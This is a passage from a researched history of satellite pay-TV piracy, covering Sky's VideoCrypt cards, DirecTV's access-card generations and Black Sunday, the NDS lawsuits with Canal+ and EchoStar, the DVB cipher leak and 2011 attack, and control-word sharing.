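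Pirates with money got the function from both the 07 and 10 cards. Keeping the 10 card's function out of public view did not protect Sky from them, but it did end the free software. It also left Sky with two main opponents, who had business premises, suppliers and bank accounts and could be taken to court.

### Two flaws that no new card could cure

A new card made old clones useless, but it had to work with the decoders people already owned and the same scrambled picture. Kuhn identified two weaknesses that resulted from these constraints.

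The first arose because every card gave identical answers, a feature that Cohen and Hashkes had advertised. The decoder added nothing of its own, so one card's answers worked in any decoder tuned to that channel. Card owners exploited this by publishing files of recorded control words. Other viewers videotaped the scrambled programme, downloaded the file and used it to unscramble the tape.

An hour of television needed a file of only about 17 kilobytes. The method needed neither the secret function nor a copy of the card, and it worked equally well with the 07 card and its successors. It was also a nuisance to use. Tape distorted the colours, some video recorders lost the hidden data, and the viewer had to wait for the file. The card owner also ran some risk, because each answer had four spare bits, in which a card could have hidden a mark identifying its owner. (Pirates of digital channels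 later shared control words live over the internet.)

The other weakness was in the picture itself. Neighbouring lines of a television picture are usually almost the same, and each scrambled line had only 256 possible cuts. A computer can try every cut for a line, keep the one that best fits the line above, and so rebuild the picture without a control word. The length of the cipher's key, 60 bits, made no difference to this attack.

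Sources date this attack to either 1994 or 1995. Kuhn's *Videocrypt Cryptanalysis*, dated 11 July 1994, includes a black-and-white still from Sky One that he had rebuilt in about seven seconds on a workstation, without using anything from a card. British television sent 50 half-frames a second, so an hour's programme would have taken the workstation about two weeks. Kuhn calculated that ten fast workstations could nearly keep up with the broadcast if he discarded 15 of every 16 points in the picture. Anderson's date of 1995 fits the later version, which kept up with the broadcast on a supercomputer.

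In 1996 the equipment for this attack still cost far more than a subscription, and the pictures were poor, so Sky lost little to it while the analogue service was important to the company. But the attack became cheaper as computers improved. No new card from News Datacom, however secure, could slow it down, so Sky's analogue service had a limited life.

### Selling clones from Ireland

Selling clones of Sky's card was illegal in Britain but legal in Ireland. Each European country tended to protect its own channels, and Syndicated Hack Watch explained in 1993 that Ireland's broadcasting law of 1990 did not cover satellite channels from abroad. Sky sued an Irish dealer, Satellite Decoding Systems, for infringing the copyright in the card's software. By March 1994 Sky had lost in the Irish High Court, and the dealer was selling large numbers of cards.

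Pirate cards were costing Sky 5% of its revenue by mid-1995, but nobody had a good count of them. *Has DSS Been Hacked?* puts the number of pirate VideoCrypt cards at 500,000. Kuhn objected to European Commission figures for pirate decoders because they did not show how many still worked after the latest countermeasure. He thought the number still working was at least a hundred times lower than the Commission's figure. Kuhn opposed the Commission's proposed law, so he had a reason to make piracy look small, but his point about cards that no longer worked is fair.

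The best-documented seller is Chris Cary, a former radio pirate. The Irish Times' *Man accused of smartcard fraud changes plea to not guilty* reports the prosecution's account of his business. After Sky had closed two other companies through the English courts, Cary moved the operation from Surrey to a shop in Dún Laoghaire, near Dublin, under the name Megatek. An associate sent genuine Sky cards to a company in Canada to be cracked. According to Anderson, the Canadian work cost $105,000.

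The Canadian bill of $105,000, about £68,000 at the time, was small for such a business. The prosecution said Megatek took £20,000 a day, with cards selling for up to £450 each, according to The Independent's *BSkyB cheat is dished by Murdoch*. At that rate, sales would have covered the bill in less than four days, before other costs. The Irish Times' *BSkyB gets order in smart card case* reports that Sky's own solicitor had given an Irish court a much lower figure, a turnover of £50,000 over three weeks. The £20,000 may have been the takings on the best days. Even on the lower figure, Cary needed only about four weeks' turnover to cover the bill.

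The prosecution said Sky had spent more than £30 million on successive cards, over 400 times what Cary had paid the Canadian company. That sum covered several generations of cards and was a response to other pirates as well as Cary, but it shows how much cheaper it was to attack a card than to replace millions of them. The prosecutor could not say how much Sky had lost in subscriptions.

Irish courts were still of little use to Sky. Sky obtained a temporary order that stopped Megatek from moving its assets, but asked the court to lift it after Megatek complained that it would have to stop trading. The Irish Times' *Curb lifted on TV card firm* reports that the judge also refused to make Megatek disclose its accounts, because Sky had not shown that the company was likely to hide its money.

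The case against Cary succeeded because the business was actually run from England. An undercover investigator took a job in the Dublin office and copied documents that showed who was running the business. Cary and his associates were arrested in June 1996. Anderson says the authorities did not want to prosecute and Sky brought a private case, but the prosecutor in court appeared for the Federation Against Copyright Theft, an industry body. Cary pleaded guilty to conspiracy to defraud, tried to withdraw the plea, and received four years in prison.

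After four months he told staff at his open prison that he was going to fetch compost, and drove away. Sky hired private detectives, who found him in Auckland, New Zealand, living under another name, with a passport in a dead man's name. The Irish Times' *Ex-head of radio station jailed* reports that he got another 15 months, to run alongside his first sentence.

A 1998 European directive required member states, including Ireland, to make commercial cloning of pay-TV cards illegal by May 2000. Kuhn had opposed it, arguing that the industry was using the law to make up for poor technical design, and that a draft would also have banned private experiments and public discussion of weaknesses.

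Specialists broke the 11 and 12 cards too, but Kuhn wrote in 2000 that they had decided not to make this public. He thought a public break of the newer cards was quite unlikely because News Datacom, by then called NDS, had learned to make what were probably the most secure smartcard chips on the market. He also noted that NDS watched the clone trade closely and that NDS and Sky had taken successful legal action against the commercial pirates of the 10 card.

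## DirecTV's four generations of access card, 1994 to 2005

DirecTV, an American satellite broadcaster that launched in 1994, sent its channels as an encrypted digital stream. This removed one weakness of Sky's analogue service, because a computer cannot rebuild an encrypted picture by comparing neighbouring lines. Pirates could still attack the smartcard, and they broke the first three generations of DirecTV's card. In 2002 they received confidential design notes for the fourth but seem not to have broken it.

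| Card | Issued | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First generation | From 1994 | Pirates broke it; new receivers came with the H card from late 1996 |
| H card | Late 1996 to early 1999 | Pirates reprogrammed it; DirecTV disabled most of the altered cards in January 2001 |
| HU card, or Period 3 | From about 1999 | Altered versions were on sale by January 2001; DirecTV finished replacing it in 2004 |
| Period 4 | From 2002 | Design notes leaked in 2002; still unbroken in 2005, according to DirecTV |

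### A first card based on Sky's

Companies promoted digital satellite television as secure enough to end piracy. DirecTV bought its security from News Datacom (later NDS), which also made Sky's cards and based DirecTV's first card on Sky's 09 card. Pirates in Britain had broken the 09 card by the end of 1994, and anyone who had studied it had a head start on breaking DirecTV's.

*DBS Primer* (1995), a guide to the new service from Scrambling News, a newsletter that covered piracy, predicted that a pirate smartcard would soon be available. Sky replaced its 09 card in October 1995, but DirecTV's next card did not reach customers until about a year later.

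### Canadian dealers and a one-way signal

DirecTV's signal also reached Canada, where the company had no licence to sell its service. According to The Register's *DirecTV attacks hacked smart cards*, selling hacked cards was not a crime there, and well-funded Canadian research was behind much of the piracy. Sky had faced a similar gap in Irish law. Because Canadians could not subscribe legally, dealers there had customers at home as well as in the United States.

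Sullivan (2002), in *Are satellite TV hackers a tool in a global conspiracy?*, cites an estimate that a new hack could be worth up to $5 million. American courts could act against dealers who sold into the United States, and DirecTV won a $19 million judgment against a Quebec couple who had supplied 80 American dealers. But dealers who operated and sold only in Canada faced little legal risk.

DirecTV also could not see who was watching, because its satellites sent the same stream to every dish and the dishes sent nothing back. When the company replaced its cards in 2002, customers had to call an automated hotline to report that they had installed the new one, which pirates had no reason to do. DirecTV therefore could not look for suspicious receivers and switch them off one at a time, so it had to broadcast to every card a test that altered cards would fail.

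### The contest over the H card

Pirates generally rewrote the software inside genuine H cards rather than making their own cards. An altered card unlocked every channel, including pay-per-view films, and once sold for several hundred dollars. The equipment for altering cards then became much cheaper, and hackers put the software online.

DirecTV could rewrite cards too, by sending new code through the receiver. The Register's report on what followed covers four years and relies largely on pirates' accounts.

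1. DirecTV broadcast a search-and-destroy program to all H cards. It looked for altered code and damaged the software in any card that contained it.
2. Pirates found a way to make their altered cards read-only, so that DirecTV could no longer write the program to them.
3. More than a year before Black Sunday, DirecTV sent a few bytes of new data to all H cards and reprogrammed the receivers to reject any card without them. A read-only card could not store the new bytes, so pirates had to add them by hand or make the card writable again.
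4. DirecTV kept adding data in this way. By November 2000 it had made 63 updates.
5. Pirates realised that the bytes were pieces of a program. After analysing it, they predicted that DirecTV would be able to disable their cards permanently.
6. On Sunday 21 January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, DirecTV sent the command. The program wrote an endless loop into a part of the card's memory that can be written only once.

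Pirates called the day "Black Sunday". They had understood the threat about two months earlier but could not just remove the program, because the receivers rejected any card without it. In effect, pirates with read-only cards had installed it themselves, a few bytes at a time, to keep watching.

This worked because DirecTV could change its receivers over the air, whereas Sky's new cards had to work with faulty decoders. The reason DirecTV waited from November to January is unclear, and one pirate called the delay "a big mystery".

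### How many cards Black Sunday destroyed

DirecTV would not say how the signal worked or how many cards it had hit, though a spokesman called it "by far our most successful effort". The published estimates differ widely:

- The Register reported that thousands of hacked H cards were circulating in the United States, and that the signal had wiped out the vast majority. Its sources were in the piracy trade.
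- Next TV's *DirecTV Drops Bomb Before the Big Game* gives a figure of 75% to 80% of hacked cards, from a pirate website in British Columbia.
- Slashdot's *DirecTV's Secret War On Hackers*, a post on a technology discussion site, is the source of the most widely repeated estimate: 100,000 cards, and 98% of the pirates' access.
- Sullivan, writing 16 months later, put the number of pirates cut off at about 300,000.

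The percentages may be shares of different totals. The signal targeted only H cards, so a count that included altered HU cards or PCs imitating a card would give a lower share. None of the sources explains where the figures of 100,000 and 300,000 come from. Even 300,000 is about 3% of the more than 10 million customers DirecTV had in 2002, far below the share of VideoCipher II decoders that pirates used.

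The Slashdot post also contains a popular story that DirecTV "signed" its attack by writing GAME OVER into the first eight bytes of each card. A commenter who claimed to know the code disputed this.

### Pirates return within months

Most of the pirates were watching again within months, according to Sullivan's source. Earlier kill signals had also trapped cards in a loop, and pirates had bought devices called "unloopers" to free them, but these didn't work on most of the cards hit on Black Sunday.

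Next TV's *Black Sunday Fix Is in for DBS Pirates* describes websites full of advertisements for replacements. One popular approach used a PC to imitate the card and kept the damaged card away from the satellite signal, so later countermeasures could not reach it. This was much less convenient than inserting a card, since it required a dedicated computer and several programs.

The man who ran one of these sites expected the method to work until DirecTV stopped broadcasting the data stream for H cards. As with VideoCipher II, stopping the old stream would also have cut off paying customers.

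Pirates could also switch to the newer HU card. It had proved harder to alter, but hacked versions were appearing on the market by Black Sunday, about two years after the card was introduced. Genuine cards were valuable because pirates needed them to make hacked ones. In December 2001, NNBW's *DirecTV warns local customers to be weary* reported recent thefts of access cards and DirecTV's advice not to let in technicians who arrived uninvited. The company was still regularly sending signals to disable altered cards, and in rare cases the signals affected legitimate customers.

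### The fourth card and its stolen design notes

In spring 2002 DirecTV began mailing its fourth-generation card, Period 4. Next TV's *Pirate-Hit DirecTV Swaps Cards Again* reports that DirecTV planned to send out more than 15 million cards in six months, at a cost of "several tens of millions of dollars". Each card cost less than $10, and the total also had to cover postage, printing and customer service.

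DirecTV hoped that some pirates would subscribe once it turned off the old signal, and the possible return was large. If the swap cost $50 million, for example, about 62,000 pirates would have had to subscribe for a year to bring in that much revenue. This estimate uses the average monthly bill of $66.95 from DirecTV's *Form 10-K* (2005), its annual report for 2004, and ignores the cost of programmes.

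DirecTV was also moving its card technology in-house from NDS. Sullivan's sources described growing frustration at NDS's failure to keep pirates out, and one said that in 2001 DirecTV had barred NDS employees from work related to card production. DirecTV sued NDS in September 2002, and preparations for the lawsuit led to the leak.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Los Angeles Man Indicted For Theft of Trade Secrets* (2003), DirecTV had guarded the design closely, keeping some of the material only in encrypted form on hard drives secured at its own premises. In August 2002 it gave trade secrets about the card to its law firm, Jones Day, which had hired an outside company to copy documents. Igor Serebryany, a 19-year-old student working for the copying company, took the secrets.

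Serebryany sent the material to the administrators of at least three hacking websites and apparently did not ask for payment, according to Cablefax's *fbi nabs teen directv hacker*. Next TV's *FBI sacks DirecTV hacker* puts the leak at hundreds of documents. Some appeared on pirate sites in September and October 2002. They included internal design notes and correspondence between DirecTV and NDS about the card's architecture and security features. The FBI concluded that Serebryany's only purpose was to help hackers break the card.

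He pleaded guilty to one count of stealing trade secrets. He was sentenced to five years' probation, including six months' home detention, and ordered to pay $146,085 in restitution (U.S. Department of Justice, *L.A. Man Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets Pertaining to 'Smart Card' Technology*, 2003).

### Did the fourth card hold?

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Los Angeles Man Arrested for Stealing Trade Secrets* (2003) calls Period 4 the only DirecTV card that pirates had not compromised. The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) repeated this in April, about seven months after the leak. The Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Man Pleads Guilty in Theft of DirecTV Secrets* reports that the hackers who received the documents were apparently unable to break the card.

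By then pirates had the design notes and the card, which any subscriber could supply. Prosecutors did not list keys among the stolen material. The leak therefore came close to the situation Kerckhoffs wanted a system to survive, although the hundreds of documents may still have left out details an attacker needed.

But those seven months were not a very demanding test, because DirecTV had not finished replacing the HU card. Pirates could still use altered HU cards instead of attacking Period 4. Replacing the old cards took until 2004, much longer than the six months DirecTV had planned. After that, pirates had to break a newer card or lose the service. DirecTV (2005) announced in March 2005 that nobody had compromised the replacements.

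Later statements agree. In its *10-K* for 2010, DirecTV warned investors that pirates had compromised its cards in the past, but said it believed its current ones were secure. Jimmy Schaeffler, a consultant, wrote in Next TV's *The State of TV Piracy In North America, Circa Q4, 2010* (2010) that DirecTV's custom card had remained unbroken for about 66 months, when he would normally have expected it to last no more than 24.

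It is less clear which card these statements describe. Schaeffler dated his to the first half of 2004, but 66 months before late 2010 is spring 2005. A 2006 copy of Wikipedia's article on DirecTV lists further cards in 2004 and 2005 and attributes the first to compatibility problems. The later statements may therefore describe Period 4's successors. They support the view that DirecTV's security held after 2004, but do not show that the card in the stolen notes lasted until 2010.

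DirecTV had an interest in calling its cards secure, and Schaeffler had advised pay-TV companies to buy more sophisticated ones. But pirates would have struggled to sell a hack in secret, because they had to advertise to find customers, as they had after Black Sunday. A hack kept private is harder to rule out, because specialists had broken Sky's 11 and 12 cards without publishing the results, and somebody could have done the same to DirecTV's.

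### Suing the people who bought the equipment

DirecTV also sued thousands of people while it replaced its cards. It could not see who was watching, so it raided companies that sold smartcard equipment and used their customer lists. In January 2004, the newsletter of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, reported that DirecTV had sent more than 150,000 letters demanding settlements of at least $3,500 (EFF, 2004). By June it had sent over 170,000 letters and filed more than 24,000 lawsuits, according to EFF's *Satellite TV Giant Will No Longer Prosecute Users for Mere Possession*.

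The EFF objected that being on a device seller's customer list did not prove that someone had stolen television. Smartcard readers and programmers had legitimate uses in computer security and research. People who had never watched DirecTV illegally had to pay for either a lawyer or a settlement. In June 2004 DirecTV agreed to stop suing people merely for owning general-purpose equipment, and promised to investigate every substantive claim of innocence. It continued to investigate buyers of unloopers and similar devices that were often designed mainly for piracy.

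It was sometimes hard to tell which kind of device a seller was offering. One company, SD Logic, said its "Universal Smart Card Terminal" was a general-purpose product. A federal judge found "overwhelming evidence" that the company's products mainly helped people decrypt DirecTV's signal illegally, and awarded $21.7 million, or $10,000 for each of about 2,170 devices.

DirecTV also tried to use a law against assembling or modifying piracy devices to punish individuals who had put altered cards into their own receivers. EFF argued in a court brief that this reading would threaten researchers, who routinely assemble and modify smartcard equipment. A federal appeals court rejected DirecTV's reading in 2007. According to Stanford CIS (2007), a law school centre that had worked on the case with EFF, the law set penalties of $10,000 to $100,000 for commercial pirates and $1,000 to $10,000 for end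 users. DirecTV's reading would have erased that distinction. According to EFF's *Court Blocks DirecTV's Heavy-Handed Legal Tactics*, the company could still sue people who actually pirated its signal.

DirecTV also targeted the dealers' finances. Its *Electronic Payment Processor No Longer Accepting Business* (2004) describes a settlement that barred PaySystems, one of Canada's largest internet payment companies, from serving merchants who sold piracy equipment. DirecTV had sued PaySystems in the autumn of 2003, so sellers evidently still had enough business then to be worth pursuing.

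### Why the newer cards lasted

The lawsuits probably discouraged some viewers, but they do not explain why nobody sold a working pirate card. American law also protected Dish Network, DirecTV's main satellite rival, but the risk of prosecution did not end commercial attacks on its cards. Schaeffler estimated that about 200,000 people were pirating Dish and the Canadian service Bell ExpressVu in 2010, costing the companies $120 million a year. In the same period, a Californian manufacturer pleaded guilty to charges over a $250,000 payment for a way to hack the card both services used.

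Schaeffler's own explanation was that DirecTV used a specialised custom card, while Dish and ExpressVu had chosen a much cheaper off-the-shelf one that had no fix for card sharing, in which one subscription supplies many other viewers. DirecTV had spent more than $25 million developing the Period 4 card. Sky's newer cards, designed by NDS, had also become much harder to break in the late 1990s, as had DirecTV's HU card, so better chips are a plausible reason for the improvement. Bringing the work in-house was not necessarily the cause. DirecTV said its own engineers were largely responsible for Period 4's design, but the Justice Department credited outside vendors with helping to develop it.

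Separate keys for each card may have helped as well, since DirecTV could then have switched off a copied card and all its clones together, as broadcasters could with VideoCipher II. DirecTV told customers with several receivers to put each new card in the receiver it was meant for, perhaps because it had tied each card to one box, or perhaps to keep its accounts in order. Separate keys alone would not have stopped pirates from rewriting the software in genuine cards, as they had with the H card, so the new card also had to resist being rewritten.

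Pirates may also have moved to EchoStar's Dish service because it had been easier to attack since 1999, when the code from its card appeared on a pirate website. But they kept attacking DirecTV in 1999 and 2000, when both services were vulnerable. DirecTV was larger, so pirates would have had more customers for a working hack. Dish's weaker security would not have protected DirecTV if DirecTV's own card had remained easy to break.

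## Digital pay-TV after 1996: published card code, a leaked cipher and shared keys

In 1999, somebody put the code from the French pay-TV group Canal+'s card online, and pirates used it to make counterfeits. But DirecTV's fourth card seems to have survived the leak of its design notes in 2002.

Canal+ and many other European operators followed the Digital Video Broadcasting (DVB) standards. Every DVB receiver unscrambled the picture with the same cipher, but each operator chose its own conditional access system to deliver the control words. Outsiders eventually obtained the code of several cards, the design of the shared cipher, and control words that were still in use. Of the three, the cipher's design was the least useful to pirates.

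### The code from Canal+'s card

Canal+ developed its own card, called SECA or MediaGuard, which other broadcasters also used. On 26 March 1999 a Canadian hacker posted code from the card's chip on his website, DR7.com, in a file named Secarom.zip. By late 1999 pirates were flooding Italy with counterfeit cards, according to the Australian Financial Review.

Canal+, which owned the Italian satellite broadcaster Telepiù, claimed that at one point nearly three million of four million users in Italy were pirates, and that it had lost more than $1 billion in business (Sullivan, 2002, *Where piracy and profits converge*). Canal+ was suing for damages at the time, so it had a reason to estimate high. But even one million pirates would have been a quarter of the audience, whereas Sky had lost 5% of its revenue to clones in the mid-1990s.

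The same card protected ONdigital, a British service that began broadcasting digital channels to ordinary rooftop aerials in 1998. ONdigital had first agreed to use a system from NDS, which made Sky's cards, but then chose Canal+'s. ONdigital claimed to be losing £100 million a year to piracy, according to The Register's *Who killed ITV Digital?* (2012). It renamed itself ITV Digital in 2001 and collapsed in early 2002, when it said 100,000 counterfeit cards were in circulation.

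Those two figures are hard to reconcile. If 100,000 counterfeit cards cost the company £100 million a year, each card cost it £1,000 a year, or about £83 a month. That was around $120 at the time, nearly twice the average DirecTV bill two years later. If each pirate would otherwise have paid £40 a month, the loss would have been £48 million a year. The company may have missed many of the cards, or its £100 million may have included other losses.

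People also disagree about whether piracy caused ITV Digital's collapse. Its former technical chief, Simon Dore, called piracy "the killer blow for the business", according to the Israeli newspaper Globes. The Register disagreed, pointing out that ITV Digital had 1.3 million subscribers when Sky's digital service had 5.7 million. A year after the launch, Sky was signing up four viewers for every one who chose ONdigital. Turning 100,000 pirates into subscribers would have increased ITV Digital's total by less than 8%, so piracy probably made a weak position worse.

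Piracy also continued elsewhere after broadcasting went digital. In a presentation about fighting piracy, Nagravision (2003) cited estimates that losses in Europe had grown from €200 million in 1996 to €1 billion in 2003. The company made a competing card and sold security to broadcasters.

### Canal+ accuses NDS

In March 2002 Canal+ sued NDS in California. Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation owned nearly 80% of NDS and also backed Sky, Canal+'s main rival. Canal+ alleged that an NDS laboratory in Israel had extracted the code from its card in 1998, and that NDS had then arranged to have the code published so that pirates would damage a competitor.

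Oliver Kommerling, a smartcard specialist who said he had helped set up the laboratory, supported the claim in a sworn statement. He said he had received a written summary of the extracted code in early 1999 and later recognised the file on DR7.com as the same one. NDS owned 40% of his company, so he had a business reason to keep quiet. But he had only NDS employees' word that NDS had supplied the file to the website.

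Canal+'s head of security also said that an NDS employee had indicated to him, by a "non-verbal method of communication", that NDS was responsible. The employee's supervisor swore that the man had denied supplying the file. The Australian Financial Review pointed out that Canal+ would also have had to prove that managers had ordered the leak, since an employee could have acted alone.

NDS denied distributing what it found in rivals' cards, though it did not deny taking the cards apart, which was common in the industry. It told the court that Canal+ was an "inept competitor" trying to shift the blame for its own failures and get a better price in merger talks. NDS also objected that Canal+ had spent a year trying to hire the employee it accused, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

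No court decided who was right. News Corporation agreed to buy Telepiù for a reported €1.5 billion, and Next TV's *News Corp. Buys Telepiu* reports that the two sides agreed to end the lawsuit as part of the deal. Canal+ dropped the suit in 2003 after the sale went through, according to Next TV's *Canal Plus Drops NDS Suit*.

A similar allegation about ONdigital resurfaced in 2012, when the BBC programme *Panorama* interviewed Lee Gibling, who had run a website called The House of Ill Compute. Its users exchanged codes for making counterfeit ONdigital cards. Gibling, whom NDS had paid, said the company had supplied codes and encouraged him to spread them. In Advanced Television's *NDS denies BBC pay-TV hack claims* (2012), NDS replied that the payments were for information that helped it catch pirates, and that it had never used the site to sabotage ONdigital. It also cited its victory in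 an American court, but that case concerned EchoStar's card.

### The EchoStar verdict

EchoStar, which ran the American satellite service Dish Network, got its cards from a joint venture with the Swiss company Kudelski, the maker of Nagra cards. Sources differ on when the card's secrets leaked, and there may have been more than one leak. A former administrator of DR7.com told Sullivan that the site had published a "master key" to EchoStar's system around the same time as the Canal+ code, in 1999. EchoStar's lawsuit concerned a December 2000 posting in which an unknown person using an alias explained how to reverse engineer the card.

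In *Echostar Satellite, et al v. NDS Group PLC, et al* (2008), the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recorded that two NDS employees had reverse engineered an EchoStar card and written a report on its weaknesses. EchoStar, which sued in 2003, alleged that NDS was also responsible for the December 2000 posting.

EchoStar had replaced more than nine million cards (Satellite Today, 2008) at a cost of $94.6 million, or about $10 a card. It wanted NDS to pay for the replacement, and its claims for lost profits and penalties brought the possible award to nearly $2 billion.

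After a four-week trial in 2008, the jury found that NDS was not responsible for the posting and had not joined a conspiracy. It did find that NDS had broken the law in a single test. In November 2000, pirate websites were claiming that a reprogrammed DirecTV card could receive EchoStar's channels, and an NDS employee tried this in front of his supervisor. The jury awarded EchoStar $45.69 in actual damages and $1,500 in statutory damages, and the judge ordered NDS not to intercept EchoStar's signal again.

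Both sides claimed victory, with Nagra announcing that EchoStar and its partner had "won a jury verdict" and NDS saying the courts had vindicated it. The trial judge had awarded legal fees to both, but in *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that only NDS had prevailed. The court called the illegal test "an incidental event" and awarded NDS $17.9 million in fees.

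The Supreme Court refused to hear EchoStar's challenge in January 2012, according to Advanced Television's *Supreme Court win for NDS* (2012). EchoStar then paid NDS $18.9 million, Next TV's *EchoStar Pays NDS $18.9M To Resolve Hacking Litigation* reported. The verdict cleared NDS of liability for the posting but did not establish who had written it.

### A confidential cipher in every receiver

DVB receivers shared a cipher called the Common Scrambling Algorithm. The consultancy Farncombe's *Towards a Replacement for the DVB Common Scrambling Algorithm* (2009) traces it to 1993, when a European industry group wanted viewers to need only one box. A shared cipher let two operators with different cards use the same scrambled broadcast, each sending control messages for its own subscribers. From 1995, European law required the cipher in every receiver that could unscramble digital television.

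The cipher's designers wanted to keep it secret and off personal computers, which they considered insecure. Manufacturers had to sign a confidentiality agreement to see the specification. According to *Brute-force Attacks on DVB-CSA1 using a low-cost FPGA-Cluster* (Daktylidis, 2017), the agreement forbade them to implement the cipher in software. The designers also made the cipher so computationally demanding that only a dedicated chip could descramble a broadcast in real time.

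Kerckhoffs would have thought the cipher's secrecy fragile, because many manufacturers needed the specification and the chips were in millions of homes. But the designers did not rely on a secret design alone, since the cipher also needed a control word.

A patent application and a technical article revealed part of the cipher's design. Then, in autumn 2002, somebody released FreeDec, a Windows program that implemented the cipher in software. Programmers reverse-engineered it and recovered the missing details, ending about eight years of secrecy.

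Researchers published the first analysis of the cipher in 2003, but neither that nor the studies that soon followed led to an attack that worked on real broadcasts. In October 2009, seven years after the leak, Farncombe wrote that nobody had yet broken it.

### The 2011 attack

In *Breaking DVB-CSA* (2011), Tews, Wälde and Weiner described what they believed was the first practical attack on the cipher itself. It relied mainly on the shortness of the key, called a control word. The control word had 64 bits, but at many stations 16 of them were a checksum that anyone could calculate from the other 48. This reduced the number of possible keys from 2⁶⁴ to 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion. Tews and colleagues didn't know whether the checksum was part of the official specification or a result of export restrictions on cryptography.

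Trying 281 trillion keys would still take far longer than a control word lasted, so the attack did most of the computation in advance and stored the results in a table. Tews and colleagues calculated that a 6-terabyte table, spread over six hard disks, would cover about 93% of keys and let a PC with a graphics card find a control word within seven seconds. One graphics card would need almost nine years to prepare the table, though several could share the work.

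They tested only a much smaller table of about 100 gigabytes. It recovered 1,057 of 23,419 randomly chosen keys, or 4.5%, close to the 5.4% they expected from its size. The test supported their calculations, but they did not demonstrate the full attack.

The attack also needed predictable data in the broadcast. An interview in front of a still background had plenty, but an old, scratched film had almost none, so a pirate would have had gaps in the picture. Tews and colleagues thought the cipher might therefore still be good enough for entertainment that nobody wanted to watch with parts missing. They considered it useless where real confidentiality mattered.

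Stations could prevent the attack by changing their own equipment but not the receivers. The few stations that kept the same key for long periods were the most exposed. With a 120-gigabyte table, an attacker could have found their key within half an hour and kept using it.

Daktylidis tried guessing the key directly. His cluster of 36 programmable chips could test every 48-bit key in about an hour and a half. A pirate would have needed about 540 such clusters to do this within ten seconds. Daktylidis concluded that this was beyond a casual attacker.

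DVB adopted a successor with a 128-bit key in 2007, but Daktylidis reported that it was still not in significant use ten years later. Operators could not switch until their subscribers had receivers that supported it. The old cipher therefore lasted partly because it was hard to replace.

### How much the cipher leak cost

The leak probably did pay-TV operators little harm. Pirates were selling counterfeit Canal+ cards in Italy in 1999, while the cipher was still secret, so its secrecy had not protected Canal+. In 2011, nine years after FreeDec appeared, every other practical attack known to Tews and colleagues still targeted the card or the delivery of control words.

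The leak did help pirates in one way, because it let programmers write free software that unscrambled a channel on a PC once it had the control words. But any ordinary DVB receiver, which anyone could buy legally, already contained a chip that could do this.

Researchers also needed the cipher's details to build the 2011 attack, but the short key would have been a weakness even if the design had stayed secret. If DVB had published the cipher in 1994, outside experts might have objected to the 48-bit keys before manufacturers built millions of receivers. This is speculation, but Wikipedia was already describing the problem by 2006, five years before Tews and colleagues published their attack.

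### Sharing control words live

DVB's designers did not require the card to protect control words on their way to the descrambler. According to Farncombe, they assumed that a stolen control word would expire before anybody could use it in another box. Leaving this connection open also helped boxes work with cards from different suppliers, so no single supplier could lock an operator in.

Fast home internet connections made the assumption false. VideoCrypt viewers had exchanged recorded control words in the 1990s, but they had to tape a programme and unscramble it later. With a permanent connection, a pirate could put a genuine card in a modified receiver and send each control word to other viewers while it was still valid. Those viewers received the scrambled picture through their own dishes and used the control words to unscramble it.

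Sharing control words takes very little bandwidth. Each is eight bytes long, so sending one every ten seconds uses less than three kilobytes per viewer for an hour of television, plus a small transmission overhead. As with VideoCrypt, the operator cannot give each customer a different control word.

A stronger cipher would not have helped, because the genuine card supplies the correct control word, whatever its length. Farncombe therefore wrote that DVB's 128-bit successor cipher "misses the point". It saw more danger in having the same descrambler in every receiver, because control words from one hacked box could work in other subscribers' boxes, and even in those of other operators that carried the same scrambled channel.

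At first, people mostly shared control words with friends or between rooms in the same house. Commercial services followed. In 2009 Farncombe found a website advertising access to European satellite channels from £20 a month, but did not check whether the service worked. That August a British court jailed a Liverpool man for reselling access to a sharing network, the first case of its kind in the UK. Farncombe doubted that closing such services would be enough, because others would replace them.

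Operators could respond by changing the control word more often, so that internet delays caused more interruptions for pirates. They could also have the card encrypt the control word so that only one particular box could read it. But the box still had to decrypt it before unscrambling the picture, so a skilled attacker who opened one box might intercept it there and supply it to everyone else.

The large conditional access suppliers could commission chips that made this harder, while smaller ones usually had to buy standard parts. Farncombe proposed letting each operator configure the descrambler differently and having devices check each other's identity before exchanging control words. A control word stolen from one operator would then not work in another's receivers. Farncombe sold security advice to operators, so it stood to gain from a redesign, but its objection to a longer key still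 holds.

### Restreaming the picture

Pirates can avoid the cipher by copying the programme after a genuine receiver has unscrambled it. A subscriber captures the picture and sends it over the internet to people who need no dish, card or descrambler. Tying a card to its box does not prevent this, because the box must still produce a picture for the paying customer.

Restreaming needs far more bandwidth than sharing control words. At 5 million bits a second, for example, an hour of video takes 2.25 gigabytes per viewer, about 780,000 times as much data as the control words for the same hour. This gave early pirates a strong reason to share control words. As connections became faster and cheaper, the difference mattered less, and restreaming had the advantage of working on any device that could play video.

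Replacing the card does not stop a restreaming service, because the pirate can subscribe again and receive the new card. The operator has to find the subscription that supplies the picture and cancel it, or have the server shut down. A hidden mark in the video can help identify the subscription, but only after the pirate has started restreaming the programme.

### DigiCipher 2 and VideoGuard

General Instrument moved its VideoCipher customers to DigiCipher 2, a digital system that did not use DVB's conditional access or cipher. Gerlinsky (2016) explained in a security conference talk, *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?*, how he had broken the version in millions of North American set-top boxes. He said the system had remained secure for more than 15 years.

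As with DirecTV's later cards, somebody could have broken DigiCipher 2 earlier and kept the break secret, though mass piracy would have been hard to hide. Pirates also had easier targets for much of that time, first DirecTV until about 2004 and then Dish Network for several years. DigiCipher 2's long record is therefore probably due partly to its competitors' weaknesses as well as its own strength.

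In Europe, NDS's VideoGuard protected Sky's digital service from its launch in 1998. Pirates had cloned Sky's analogue cards on a large scale, but they did not do the same with its digital cards, even though they were breaking the cards NDS supplied to DirecTV in the same years. Sky provided its own boxes and tied each card to one box, so its film and sports channels would not play if a subscriber moved the card to another. It also replaced all its cards in 2002–03 and again in 2009.

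VideoGuard did have failures. Hobbyists reverse engineered enough of it to use a genuine Sky card in other companies' receivers. They could watch only the channels the card's owner had paid for, but people could also use a receiver outside Sky's control to share control words. Sky's 2009 cards were apparently meant to close this gap. In 2014 a BBC investigation found companies in south London offering pirated Sky channels for £10 a month, half the starting price on the website Farncombe had found five years earlier.

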